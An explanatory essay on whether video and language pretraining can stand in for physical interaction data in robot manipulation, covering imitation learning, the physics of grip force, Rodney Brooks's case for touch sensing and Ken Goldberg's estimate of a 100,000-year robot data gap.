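# Can video and language pretraining replace physical interaction data for robots?

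## What robots learn from, and what each kind of data leaves out

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's behavior from data instead of programming each movement by hand. Training produces a policy, a function that turns the robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Manipulation means moving or changing objects by gripping, pushing, turning or fitting them, and a manipulation policy needs many examples of such handling to work reliably.

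Robot recordings are scarce. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that language models learned from text people had already written for other reasons, but no equivalent public stock of robot recordings exists. Developers have therefore turned to data without robots: text, photographs and video of people at work. They first train a model on this large, broad data (pretraining), then on a smaller set of recordings close to the robot's actual job (post-training). Roboticists disagree about how much physical data pretraining can replace. Critics point out that ordinary cameras do not measure touch or force. Others expect enough human video, simulation or a few well-placed sensors to make up for the missing data.

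### Learning by imitation

In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the robot's camera images and joint positions. The operator may move a small copy of the robot's arm, hold virtual-reality controllers, or wear gloves that track the fingers. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot data, also includes demonstrations in which a person guides the robot's arm by hand.

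Each training example pairs an observation with an action. The observation contains the camera images at one instant, the robot's proprioception (its readings of its own joint positions and, sometimes, motor effort) and often a written instruction. The action is what the operator had the robot do next, expressed as joint angles or a gripper position. During training, the policy receives only the observation and predicts an action. A program measures the error between the prediction and the operator's action, then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to reduce it. For example, if the operator moved the gripper 10 mm to the right and the policy predicts 4 mm, the error is 6 mm. After many such adjustments, the predictions come close to what the operator did.

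Behavioral cloning trains a policy π on pairs (oₜ, aₜ) of observations and actions from the demonstrations. Training looks for a policy with a small average error between its predicted action π(oₜ) and the demonstrated action aₜ, often measured by the squared distance ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖². *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) examines action chunking, a common refinement in which the policy predicts the next several actions at once. The robot carries out the first few, and then the policy predicts a new batch.

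Google's RT-2, announced in 2023, was the first vision-language-action model, meaning that it was trained on images and text, then trained further to output robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how RT-2 took in a camera image and a request, such as moving a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, and returned a string of eight numbers. Three of them set the gripper's position, three its rotation and one its opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera supplied a new image, and the process repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

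A position command can carry information about force indirectly, even though it is not a force measurement. Many controllers make a robot's fingers behave like springs. If the operator commands the fingers to close 10 mm further than a rigid object allows, the motors push in proportion to that shortfall. At a stiffness of 300 newtons per meter, for example, a 10 mm shortfall produces 3 N of force and a 20 mm shortfall produces 6 N, while the fingers stay in the same place. A teleoperated recording that stores both the command and the actual joint positions keeps a trace of this difference in force, which a video of the same grasp does not capture.

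When a policy learns by imitation, the program corrects it against the operator's action and never checks whether the can reached the photograph. Dataset builders also often discard failed attempts. Ye and colleagues warn that a policy trained on successes gets little guidance on how to recover when something goes wrong. Recordings of the robot's own trials can supply that guidance, especially when a person takes over at the moment of trouble. Ye and colleagues summarize clothes-folding experiments with a household dataset called PrimeBot, in which additional expert demonstrations helped less and less while human corrections at points of failure kept helping.

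### What each source records

| Source | Images | Motion | Robot commands | Contact and force | What limits supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and still images | Yes | No | No | No | Plentiful, but only indirectly relevant to movement |
| Web video | Yes | Visible, not measured | No | No | Plentiful, but without labels for the actions behind each change |
| Egocentric video with hand tracking | Yes | Hand and camera positions, measured or estimated | No; developers must derive them | Rarely, through gloves or other wearables | Wearers' time, devices, tracking errors when the hand is out of view |
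| Handheld grippers with cameras | Yes | Gripper position and opening | No joint commands; developers convert the gripper's path | In some newer designs | A person and a device for every recording; tracking and calibration |
| Teleoperation | Yes | Joint positions | Yes | Only if the robot carries sensors | A robot, an operator and a reset for every attempt |
| A robot's own trials | Yes | Joint positions | Yes | Only if the robot carries sensors | Robot time, resets, supervision, the current policy's skill |
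| Simulation | Rendered | Exact | Yes | Computed from approximate physics | Building objects, scenes and tasks; accuracy of the physics |

Ye and colleagues arrange these sources as a pyramid, with robot recordings at the top and general web data at the base, because data that is easier to collect in bulk tends to look less like a robot at work. Robot recordings are expensive and slow to collect. According to Lee, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots to produce RT-2's training set, and human operators took 17 months to perform just over 130,000 demonstrations. That is roughly 19 per robot per day. Potter adds that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful, and that operators often cannot feel what the robot touches. Teleoperation is therefore weakest on delicate handling, where physical data matters most.

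Egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint and usually showing the hands at work, can be collected without a robot, but it contains no commands that a robot could execute. Developers have to track the hands and then retarget the motion, which means converting it into movements that a particular robot hand can make. According to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), tracking errors carry through to what the policy learns. These errors do the most harm where the hand touches an object, which is also where the view is poorest. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (2026) observes that the hand covers the surfaces it is touching.

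Handheld grippers are a middle option between human video and teleoperation. A person carries a gripper fitted with a camera, and software reconstructs the gripper's path through space. *EgoLive* (2026), which introduces an egocentric dataset, describes these devices as typically tailored to specific robots, while Ye and colleagues consider the path comparatively easy to reuse on different arms. Reuse depends largely on the robot's hand, because a path recorded with a two-jawed gripper suits another two-jawed gripper but doesn't specify how most fingers of a five-fingered hand should move.

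Contact is the least recorded kind of information in every source except simulation, though some datasets do include it. Of the 44 real-robot datasets that Ye and colleagues tabulate, 16 list some force, torque or touch signal, as do 11 of their 21 handheld-gripper datasets. A simulator calculates contact at every step, so it can supply any amount of contact data, and for some skills that is enough. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes how Figure, which makes humanoid robots, had a virtual robot attempt to walk millions of times, with a program scoring each attempt. The resulting policy also worked on the physical robot. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because friction, deformation and motor delay all affect the outcome and simulators only approximate them. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance on a physical robot the sim-to-real gap.

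### Why film does not determine force

Take a cup with a mass of 0.3 kg, held still between two fingers on opposite sides. It weighs 0.3 × 9.8 ≈ 2.94 N. Only friction keeps it from sliding down, and each finger can supply friction of at most μN, where N is the force with which the finger presses and μ, the coefficient of friction, expresses how well the two surfaces grip each other. The cup stays up if

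2μN ≥ 2.94 N, so N ≥ 2.94 / (2μ).

With μ = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 N. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.25, the minimum rises to 5.9 N. The two grasps can look the same on video, because the fingers are in the same places and the cup is motionless in both.

These are only minimums. A person may squeeze the dry cup with 10 N, and because the extra push from one finger cancels the extra push from the other, the cup's motion doesn't show how hard they are squeezing. *DexCanvas* (2025), a dataset of human hand manipulation, makes the more general point that contacts with identical geometry can involve very different forces. A policy that copied the grip used on the dry cup could drop the wet one. Always gripping hard would not solve the problem either, because it could crush a paper cup.

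Video contains cues about material as well as geometry, such as the shine of water or the look of paper, and a model can learn what force usually accompanies them. Ye and colleagues cite EgoTac, a model trained on more than 5.7 million pairs of images and touch readings, whose average force error stayed below 0.06 N on data similar to its training data. *ForceBand* (2026), however, reports that a wristband that reads the electrical activity of muscles estimated force with roughly half the error of image-based estimators. The two experiments used different data, so their errors can't be compared directly. Both results are consistent with appearance predicting force well when new objects resemble familiar ones, and poorly when two similar-looking cups differ in how slippery or full they are.

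### How a policy manages without a force sensor

Imitation teaches a robot position, and soft fingers are one way to make grip force less sensitive to position errors. If a finger has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, closing it 1 mm too far adds 10 N to the grip. At 500 N/m, the same error adds 0.5 N.

Soft fingers also bend visibly, so an ordinary camera can be used to roughly measure force. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) pressed a flexible 3D-printed gripper against force sensors for a total of 47.5 minutes and trained a model to estimate the force from images of the bending fingers. The model's average error was 0.91 N, compared with 4.20 N for an estimate based on the gripper motor's current. The two cup grasps differ by 2.9 N, so the image-based estimate would usually be accurate enough to tell them apart, while the motor-based estimate would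 not.

Chen and colleagues then used the model to label 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks, and trained a policy that proposes actions and predicts the forces they will produce. The robot either executed one proposal drawn at random, or drew 32 and executed the one whose predicted force was closest to a target taken from the demonstrations. Each method had 15 trials per task. With the second method, successes rose from 0 to 11 for picking berries, from 7 to 13 for lifting an empty soda can, from 4 to 11 for inserting a plug, and from 1 to 7 for pivoting a metal plate upright. Some of the gain may come from choosing consistently among many proposals, because the experiment did not include a selection rule unrelated to force for comparison. The robot worked without a force sensor, but the labels used to train it depended on those 47.5 minutes of measured presses.

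Motor readings may still be a useful source of force data, despite their poor results in that comparison. *VisForce* (2026) estimated grip force from the finger actuators of a robot hand. A policy that received the current and desired force in visual form lifted an egg in 70% of attempts and a toothpaste tube in 80%. When force was supplied as state readings and the goal in words, the rates fell to 35% and 5%. A force signal was evidently not enough unless the policy made use of it.

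When a robot succeeds without force data, the simplest explanation is often that the task tolerates error. A gripper can pinch a towel with 5 N or 20 N without damaging it, and if a corner lands in the wrong place, the next image shows the mistake. Teleoperators fold laundry without feeling anything through the controls, so the images must contain enough information for the task, at least for someone who already knows how cloth behaves.

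### Coarse and contact-rich tasks

Folding towels and moving boxes are coarse tasks, because success depends mainly on where things end up and a wide range of forces will work. A task is contact-rich when success depends on the forces at the points of contact. *ForceFlow* (2026) gives two examples. A robot that stamps documents may face anything from one sheet to a stack of 50, and its cameras barely register the difference in height. A policy that uses only vision tends to aim for an average height, so it presses too lightly on thin stacks and collides with thick ones. The other example is pump bottles of hand sanitizer, whose springs vary in strength, so the distance the pump travels does not reliably show whether it has dispensed anything.

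The same task can be coarse or contact-rich depending on the object. Lifting a full soda can is coarse, but lifting an empty one is contact-rich because slightly too much force permanently dents it. Dexterity, or skilled manipulation with fingers, is mostly contact-rich. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) defines a dexterous hand as one that can change an object's pose without putting it down, which requires fingers to break and remake contact while the hand keeps its grip. Each finger can push on the object but not pull it, and the equations of motion change form whenever a finger makes or breaks contact.

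Success rates show how well these methods work only if readers know how success was defined and how many trials were run. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on dexterous manipulation. Of these, 98 give a criterion for success, and no two give the same one. One counts a grasp as successful after half a second in the air, while another requires 20 seconds. Only 70 of the papers report how many trials their success rates are based on. Rates based on few trials are imprecise. The berry-picking result, 11 successes in 15 trials, is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate from about 45% to 92%. A tester would need about 300 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts.

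Whether video and language pretraining can replace physical interaction data therefore depends on which data they would replace (the broad robot recordings used in pretraining, demonstrations of the robot's own job, or measurements of touch), which tasks the robot must do, and how reliably it must do them.

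## The case that touch is the missing data

The best-known argument that robots need touch data is Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks argues that filming people's hands, as Figure and Tesla were doing to train their humanoids, will not produce dexterous robots. He formerly directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and began building humanoid robots in 1992. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He recalls investors asking why the company bothers when humanoids will soon do most jobs.

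His argument has four steps:

1. Speech recognition, image labeling and language models succeeded by learning from signals that engineers already knew how to capture, store and preprocess.
2. Engineers have no such tradition for touch. They cannot record a touch sensation, send it somewhere else and replay it to another person.
3. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
4. Video of hands leaves touch out, so it is the wrong data for learning dexterity.

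Brooks also argues that developers are wrong to train robots to map sensing directly to action, since people seem to follow a plan and adjust it based on what they feel.

Brooks argues by analogy from speech and images to robot hands, and he writes only that what held for the earlier successes is "likely" to hold for dexterity. He is firmer about video, which he thinks cannot possibly be enough by itself.

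### Engineered front ends

Brooks developed the first part of the argument in reply to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In March 2019 Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Brooks answered six days later that people had put plenty of knowledge into the successful systems too, mostly in how they prepared the data.

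Speech recognition shows what he means. Software typically samples the microphone signal, perhaps 16,000 times a second, and boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants. It then cuts the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures the strength of the sound in a series of frequency bands for each frame. Learning starts only after these steps. Engineers worked out much of this processing in the 20th century to fit more telephone calls onto a wire, and they could check it by listening to whether the words were still understandable after compression.

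Software arranges a camera's pixel values into a grid, so that neighboring points in the scene are neighbors in the data. A convolutional network then applies the same small pattern detectors at every position, so it recognizes a cat in the lower left corner the same way as a cat at the top. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an early network of this kind in the 1970s, drawing on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For text, a program splits the input into fragments from a set of roughly 50,000 for English, and converts each fragment into a list of numbers, which is 12,288 numbers long in GPT-3.

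Newer image models weaken this part of the case. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and learn from data how the patches relate, without the convolutional network's built-in rule that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. They match convolutional networks when they have enough training images but tend to do worse when they have few. The language example is also weaker than the speech example, because people choose the length of each list of numbers but training sets the numbers themselves. A hand-built front end seems to reduce how much data a system needs, and a system with enough data can manage with less hand-built structure. This doesn't help robotics much, because nobody can download billions of touch recordings to make up for a poor front end.

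The claim that engineers have no tradition for touch also needs qualifying, because developers record contact in some of their datasets. But nobody can test a touch recording the way telephone engineers tested sound, by playing it back to a person and asking whether anything important is missing. As a result, nobody knows which parts of the signal a recording must keep.

Brooks points to one promising way of collecting such data, a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The wearer puts a hand into a glove with a robot hand rigidly attached, parallel to the wearer's own and about 10 cm away. Moving the fingers moves the robot's fingers, and moving the arm carries the robot hand to the object. Touch sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record the contact. The wearer feels force feedback only at the finger joints. Brooks first wrote that actuators also stimulated the wearer's fingertips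 and palm, but he corrected this after a reader questioned it and he checked with Agrawal.

The device records touch on the robot's hand, in the form the robot will later receive, so there is no need to measure what human skin feels. It does not record the forces that wearers feel and control with their arms. Wearers also work without most of the fingertip sensation that Brooks considers essential, so their demonstrations may be clumsier than bare-handed work.

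### What fingertips supply

Brooks argues that dexterity depends on touch, drawing mainly on the work of Roland Johansson, who has studied the human hand for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. According to a review of Johansson's work from 1979, the hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. About 1,000 of them are at the tip of each finger, so the five fingertips hold nearly 30% of the total in a small fraction of the skin.

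The receptors come in four types. Two respond mainly when pressure changes, and two keep responding while it lasts. In each pair, one type covers a tiny patch of skin and the other a much larger one. Merkel cell complexes respond to gentle indentation and help a person feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Ruffini endings detect stretching of the skin, and the deeper Pacinian corpuscles detect vibrations from farther away. Muscles and tendons also signal how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling. A single pressure reading for each robot finger captures very little of this.

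When people grip an object, they first guess by sight how much force it needs, then use touch to correct the guess. Johansson describes how people judge what an object is made of, predict the force from the density they expect, and adapt quickly if they were wrong. Someone who mistakes the wet cup in the earlier example for a dry one starts with too little force. As the cup begins to slip, they feel the vibration in their fingertips and can squeeze harder while the movement is still too small to see easily. A camera can't detect the slip until the cup has moved far enough to change the image.

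Johansson's laboratory also produced Brooks's most vivid evidence, a pair of films in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. With normal sensation, this takes her seven seconds. In the second film, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, but she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. She tries repeatedly to take a match from the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She goes back to the box, straightens the matches, gets hold of one, and fumbles to turn it the right way round before lighting it. The whole task takes her about four times as long.

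The films show one person making two attempts, and she did light the match. They are also ambiguous because she had learned the skill with touch. Years of feeling matches may have taught her things she could still use when numb, in which case a robot that never had touch would do worse. But she had not practiced without touch, so the film may understate what someone could learn to do. A manipulation researcher who commented on the essay as Oliver took the second view. He was struck that she found a new strategy within about 20 seconds after a lifetime of relying on her fingertips, and he expected that with practice she would become about as good without sensation as with it. Nobody in this debate has reported that experiment, though it would be simple. A volunteer could practice with numbed fingertips for some weeks while a researcher timed each attempt.

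How much the films matter also depends on whether speed is part of Brooks's claim, and his replies to readers differ on this. He told one reader that humanoid makers are betting on doing everything people do at the same speed. Another reader suggested that a slow robot working around the clock would still be useful, and Brooks answered that he was not arguing about speed at all, and that current approaches would not learn the tasks, "Period." If speed is not part of his claim, the numbed woman is a weak example, because she completed the task.

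People who have never had touch are a better test, because they have no habits learned through touch to rely on. A reader gave the example of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that, judging by the videos he had seen, her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the counterexample of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognizing several objects there by feel and pulling out the right one. Stenger's case shows that a person can learn a useful range of everyday manual tasks without touch, but not that anyone can learn the full human range, which developers promise when they describe humanoids as full replacements for workers.

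A third comparison is surgery, where surgeons have for years stitched tissue using robots that return little or no force to their hands. They judge tension by watching the thread and tissue deform. These surgeons are highly trained and already know how tissue feels, so this is evidence more about what information a good camera view contains than about how to learn the skill.

The design of the hand also affects how much sensing it needs. Oliver reported that his group's soft robot hand could manipulate objects for long periods with no sensing at all, even as gravity changed direction relative to the hand, because the soft material adapted to the object. He still agreed with Brooks that dexterity will eventually need sensing. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) similarly concedes that it may be possible to train a suction gripper on purely visual data. A suction cup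 bends to fit what it picks up, so once the robot has chosen where to place it, the suction and the soft materials complete the grasp. His objection to video therefore applies mainly to hands with many fingers, which are the kind humanoid companies want.

### Plans that touch adjusts

Brooks's claim that robots learn the wrong thing would apply even if developers had ideal touch data. Most policies map current sensor readings to an immediate action. Brooks suspects that people instead carry out a plan made of subtasks, and that sensation changes how they carry it out. He cites his own experience and haptics research, including Johansson's work on how people learn to link the phases of an action. He was tentative about this in the essay, but by January 2026 he was confident that robots would be trained on the wrong data and learn the wrong thing for at least the next ten years.

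In symbols, a direct map chooses the action aₜ from the current observation oₜ alone:

aₜ = π(oₜ).

A policy with a plan also keeps track of the current stage zₜ, and updates the stage as new readings arrive:

aₜ = π(oₜ, zₜ), zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, oₜ).

Driving a screw shows why the stage matters. The head of the screw looks much the same after every turn, and the robot should stop when the resistance rises. A policy with stages can turn until the force reading rises, then switch to "withdraw" and stay there. A direct map can also react to the rise, but once the screwdriver lifts off, the resistance disappears and the readings look much as they did before the screw was tight, so the robot may start turning again.

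Developers have already moved partly away from the direct map. In action chunking, a policy commits the robot to a short series of movements. Figure's Helix 02, released in early 2026, has separate parts for reasoning about long tasks, connecting sensors to motors and controlling the whole body, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a robotics newsletter. It also uses touch sensors and cameras in its palms, so the robot no longer relies on vision alone. These designs include more planning than Brooks allows for, but they do less to show that touch can adjust a plan quickly, because a robot ordinarily finishes a chunk before responding to a new touch reading.

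### What teleoperation leaves out

Brooks takes much of his criticism of robot demonstrations from Benjie Holson, who works with him at Robust.AI, so theirs are not independent opinions. Holson (2025), in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, listed four general weaknesses of robots that learn from teleoperation:

- **Force at the wrist.** A robot can perform only as well as its operator, and operators have no good standard way to feel the forces on the robot's arm.
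- **Finger control.** Operators find it hard to do much more with a robot's fingers than open and close them.
- **Touch.** Human hands are full of sensors, and nobody can yet build anything close to that into a robot hand in a form that a remote operator could use.
- **Precision.** Judging from videos, Holson put it at about 1 to 3 cm.

He noted exceptions to each weakness. For example, Toyota's research institute had trained robots with force control on a large rig. The company Generalist had shown movements accurate to less than a centimeter, so he blamed the imprecision more on teleoperation than on the learned models. He argued that folding laundry suits robots with all four weaknesses.

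Holson then set 15 household tasks that he thought would force developers to overcome these limits. They included spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out, using a key and peeling an orange. A robot could take up to ten times as long as he did, but it had to work autonomously and be filmed in a single unedited video.

Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. When Holson visited, he learned that its robots had no force sensing, as he told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*. Cameras on the wrists, close to the fingers, let the model infer force from how things deform. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for instance, the knife bends and the bread gives way. Holson had expected such tasks to need force feedback, many-fingered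 hands or waterproofing, and wrote, "I was wrong on all those counts."

This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that everyday handling needs touch sensors. It also passes a version of the telephone engineer's check. The policy had only its cameras to view the scene and no touch sensing, so the information it received must have been enough for the attempts that succeeded.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%, and the company describes its policies as often inconsistent. It had not tried to maximize reliability, and it collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks, so more data or practice might raise the rate without any touch sensor. The failures could equally come from forces that the cameras could not reveal. Telling which explanation is right would require a comparison in which the same robot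 has touch sensors. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step toward handling such variety seems to take about ten times as much data.

The result is also weak evidence about Brooks's main target, which is training on video of people. Physical Intelligence trained on teleoperated demonstrations, starting from π0.6, a vision-language-action model it had already trained on a lot of robot data. When the company started from an ordinary vision-language model instead, the robot completed none of the tasks and got on average 9% of the way through them, compared with 72% for the full system. The successful robot was therefore trained on a great deal of physical interaction data, though none of it came from touch sensors. The robot also used simple two-jawed grippers. It could not peel the orange without a tool, which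 Holson's rules forbade, and could not hang the shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

### Other versions of the case, and what would refute it

Since Brooks's essay, others have argued for touch on somewhat different grounds. *Physical AI's next hurdle is not walking, but grasping* (Liao, 2026) reports that an MIT professor named touch, force and real-world control as the central challenge for robots, ahead of bigger models and faster computing. An article in The Independent argues from human development, saying that a fetus becomes sensitive to touch at around eight weeks, long before sight or hearing work reliably, and that early touch may teach infants about weight, resistance and support. This is a reason to think touch is a good way to learn, though a robot need not learn in the same order as a baby.

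Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, attributes part of the problem to hardware. He writes that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none has made sensors that small withstand heavy use. If so, the shortage of touch data will be slow to fix even for developers who agree with Brooks, because a fingertip that wears out quickly is poorly suited to recording thousands of hours of work. Newman also thinks controlling a hand may be as hard as building one, a problem that better sensors alone would not solve.

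Brooks's critics have mostly disputed how much his conclusion matters. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in a Deccan Herald profile that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the argument about touch. The robotics researcher Chris Paxton publicly disagreed with the essay, but the profile does not give his reasons.

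Others object that a machine may not need the senses people use. One reader of the essay proposed infrared, ultrasound and other sensors as substitutes for touch, and Brooks replied that he didn't object to those, only to training on ordinary color cameras alone. Another reader pointed to language models, which learned to write fluently without the experience of the world that many researchers had thought essential. Brooks concedes in the essay that this surprised him. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because a language model's training data contains the kind of text it must produce, whereas video of hands does not record the forces a robot must produce.

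Brooks has not softened his forecasts. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he kept open an older forecast that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. Neither forecast tests his argument about data very well, since robot hands could remain poor because motors break, or become excellent because developers add touch.

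A better test would use two tasks that he says no humanoid company has shown: grasping objects that are out of sight, and picking up and manipulating several small objects at once in one hand. He would be wrong if a robot with a many-fingered hand learned both tasks from camera images alone, with no touch or force signal in training or operation, and did them with unfamiliar objects about as reliably as a factory worker. A robot that needed touch data in training but could then work from its cameras would refute only part of his view. Chen and colleagues' gripper, which learned from measured presses and then ran without a force sensor, is a small example of this.

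Reaching into a bag is the hardest of these tasks for a camera-only robot, because a camera outside the bag cannot see what the fingers touch inside. Tiny cameras on the fingers might help. Motor readings might also help, since a motor works harder when a finger meets an obstacle, but Brooks told one reader that these readings will not be enough and that some of the sensing has to be in the skin. A robot that could find the right keys in a pocket using only motor readings would prove him wrong about the skin, but it would still be relying on a crude form of touch.

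## The case that robots are 100,000 years of data short

Brooks objects to the kind of data that developers collect for robots, while Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects mainly that there is far too little of it. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized training set would be ready in 100,000 years.

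Goldberg does not expect general-purpose robots to take 100,000 years. He agrees with Sutton that general learning methods will eventually produce them, and he uses the figure to argue that teleoperation alone will not do so soon. He proposes putting robots into paid work now, with the help of conventional engineering, and recording data as they work. He has a stake in this proposal because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines are one of his two main examples.

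Goldberg also shares some of Brooks's doubts. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), he agreed that robotics may have "lost its way." But the data gap is a separate problem from missing touch, because even if every robot had perfect touch sensors, someone would still have to record the hours of robot data.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Goldberg converts the tokens in a training set into the time a person would take to get through them. He calls the conversion commonly accepted and credits it to a November 2024 post on X by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. His editorial does not give the number of tokens, the reading speed or the time a person spends on each image. Text alone is enough to produce a number of the same size, as this illustration shows:

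1. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts the training sets of that time at about 15 trillion tokens.
2. At 0.75 English words per token, a common rule of thumb, that makes 11.25 trillion words.
3. At 238 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed for an adult, those words take 47.3 billion minutes.
4. A year has 525,960 minutes, so the reading takes about 90,000 years.

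Black may have used other inputs, but the arithmetic behind Goldberg's figure is clearly reasonable for a 2024 model. The figure is based on reading 24 hours a day, though. At eight hours a day, the same reading would take 270,000 years.

The answer also depends heavily on which language model is used for comparison. Potter gives GPT-3's training set as about 300 billion tokens, which would take 1,800 years to read. He also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, or 1.8 million years of reading. Language-model training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so a gap defined this way keeps growing even while robot developers collect more data. But larger text datasets don't increase the amount of data a robot needs to learn a task such as folding a towel.

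### How much data exists

Goldberg's one year of robot data is about 8,800 hours. That is close to the roughly 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence collected in a year to train π0, its first general robot model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT* in the robotics newsletter It Can Think. Public collections are smaller, and the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks in September 2026, ABC-130K, had 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. Ambi has much more because its machines record while they work. Goldberg reports 22 years of data, or about 193,000 hours, from four years of sorting.

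Recordings of people are far more plentiful. *Egocentric-100K*, a dataset of factory work filmed from the workers' viewpoint, contains 100,405 hours, about seven per worker on average. NVIDIA's Human-1M pairs egocentric video with continuous tracking of the head and hands. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that the company has one million hours internally and has released a tenth of them. Docca (2026), writing for NVIDIA in *Practice Makes Precise*, confirms the release of 100,000 hours, which the company used to train its GR00T 2 robot model. *HumanNet* (2026) describes another corpus of one million hours. Build AI, the company behind *Egocentric-100K*, released a set of roughly a million hours in April 2026, according to *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a blog post by the data-labeling company Labellerr.

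Generalist's *GEN-1* announcement describes a pretraining dataset of more than half a million hours of "physical interaction data" that, despite the name, contains no robot data. People recorded it while wearing low-cost devices, according to The Robot Report. The roughly 270,000 hours of data for GEN-0, which Generalist introduced in November 2025, were collected the same way. After pretraining GEN-1, Generalist used about one hour of robot data for each result it showed.

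| Who performs the task | Dataset | Hours | Years, day and night | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | ABC-130K | 3,500 | 0.4 | Largest open set, September 2026 |
| Robots | Largest teleoperated set in Goldberg's editorial | about 8,800 | 1 | August 2025 |
| Robots | Physical Intelligence's data for π0 | about 10,000 | 1.1 | One year of collection |
| Robots | Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 | 22 | Package sorting |
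| People | Human-1M, open part | 100,000 | 11 | Hand and head tracking |
| People | *Egocentric-100K* | 100,405 | 11 | Factory work |
| People | Generalist, GEN-0 | about 270,000 | 31 | Wearable devices |
| People | Generalist, GEN-1 | over 500,000 | over 57 | Wearable devices |
| People | Human-1M, whole collection | 1 million | 114 | Nine-tenths closed |
| People | *HumanNet* | 1 million | 114 | Video |
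| People | Build AI, April 2026 | about 1 million | 114 | Open |
| Mixed | All of YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | about 307 million | 35,000 | Only partly about handling objects |
| None | Goldberg's reading time for text and images | about 877 million | 100,000 | The yardstick |

The human collections may share footage, so adding up the rows could count some hours twice. Even a million hours of human recordings is only about 0.1% of Goldberg's 100,000 years, and Ambi's data is about 0.02%. YouTube would cover a third, but Goldberg does not think developers can use most of that footage. They would have to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images, and he does not expect anyone to manage that in the foreseeable future. The newer human datasets partly avoid this problem because the wearer's device tracks the hands during filming.

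Developers seldom publish what an hour of data costs. The newsletter It Can Think guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year on suitably varied tasks would cost about $1 billion. That is about $114 per robot-hour if the robots run nonstop, or more than $1,100 per hour of useful data if, as the newsletter assumes, only about a tenth of the time yields any. Data can also be collected without robots, by filming people. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras in the cleaners' caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Understanding AI suspects that the offer may have been a gimmick, so it is weak evidence that the footage is worth what a cleaning costs.

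### What a second of robot data is worth

Reading time does not measure information. A person reading at 238 words a minute takes in about 5.3 tokens a second, so when Goldberg compares years of reading with years of robot recordings, he in effect counts each second of robot data as 5.3 tokens. The general formula is

years needed = T / (r × 31,557,600),

where T is the number of tokens the robot model is supposed to need, r is the number of useful tokens in a second of recording, and 31,557,600 is the number of seconds in a year. With T = 15 trillion and r = 5.3, the answer is again about 90,000 years.

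For r, the newsletter It Can Think explicitly assumes that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame is worth one token, because most frames nearly repeat the one before. For T, it uses 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set of Meta's Llama 2. This gives about 6,340 years (the newsletter has 6,377, a small arithmetic error). A real robot would not collect useful data every second, so the newsletter multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

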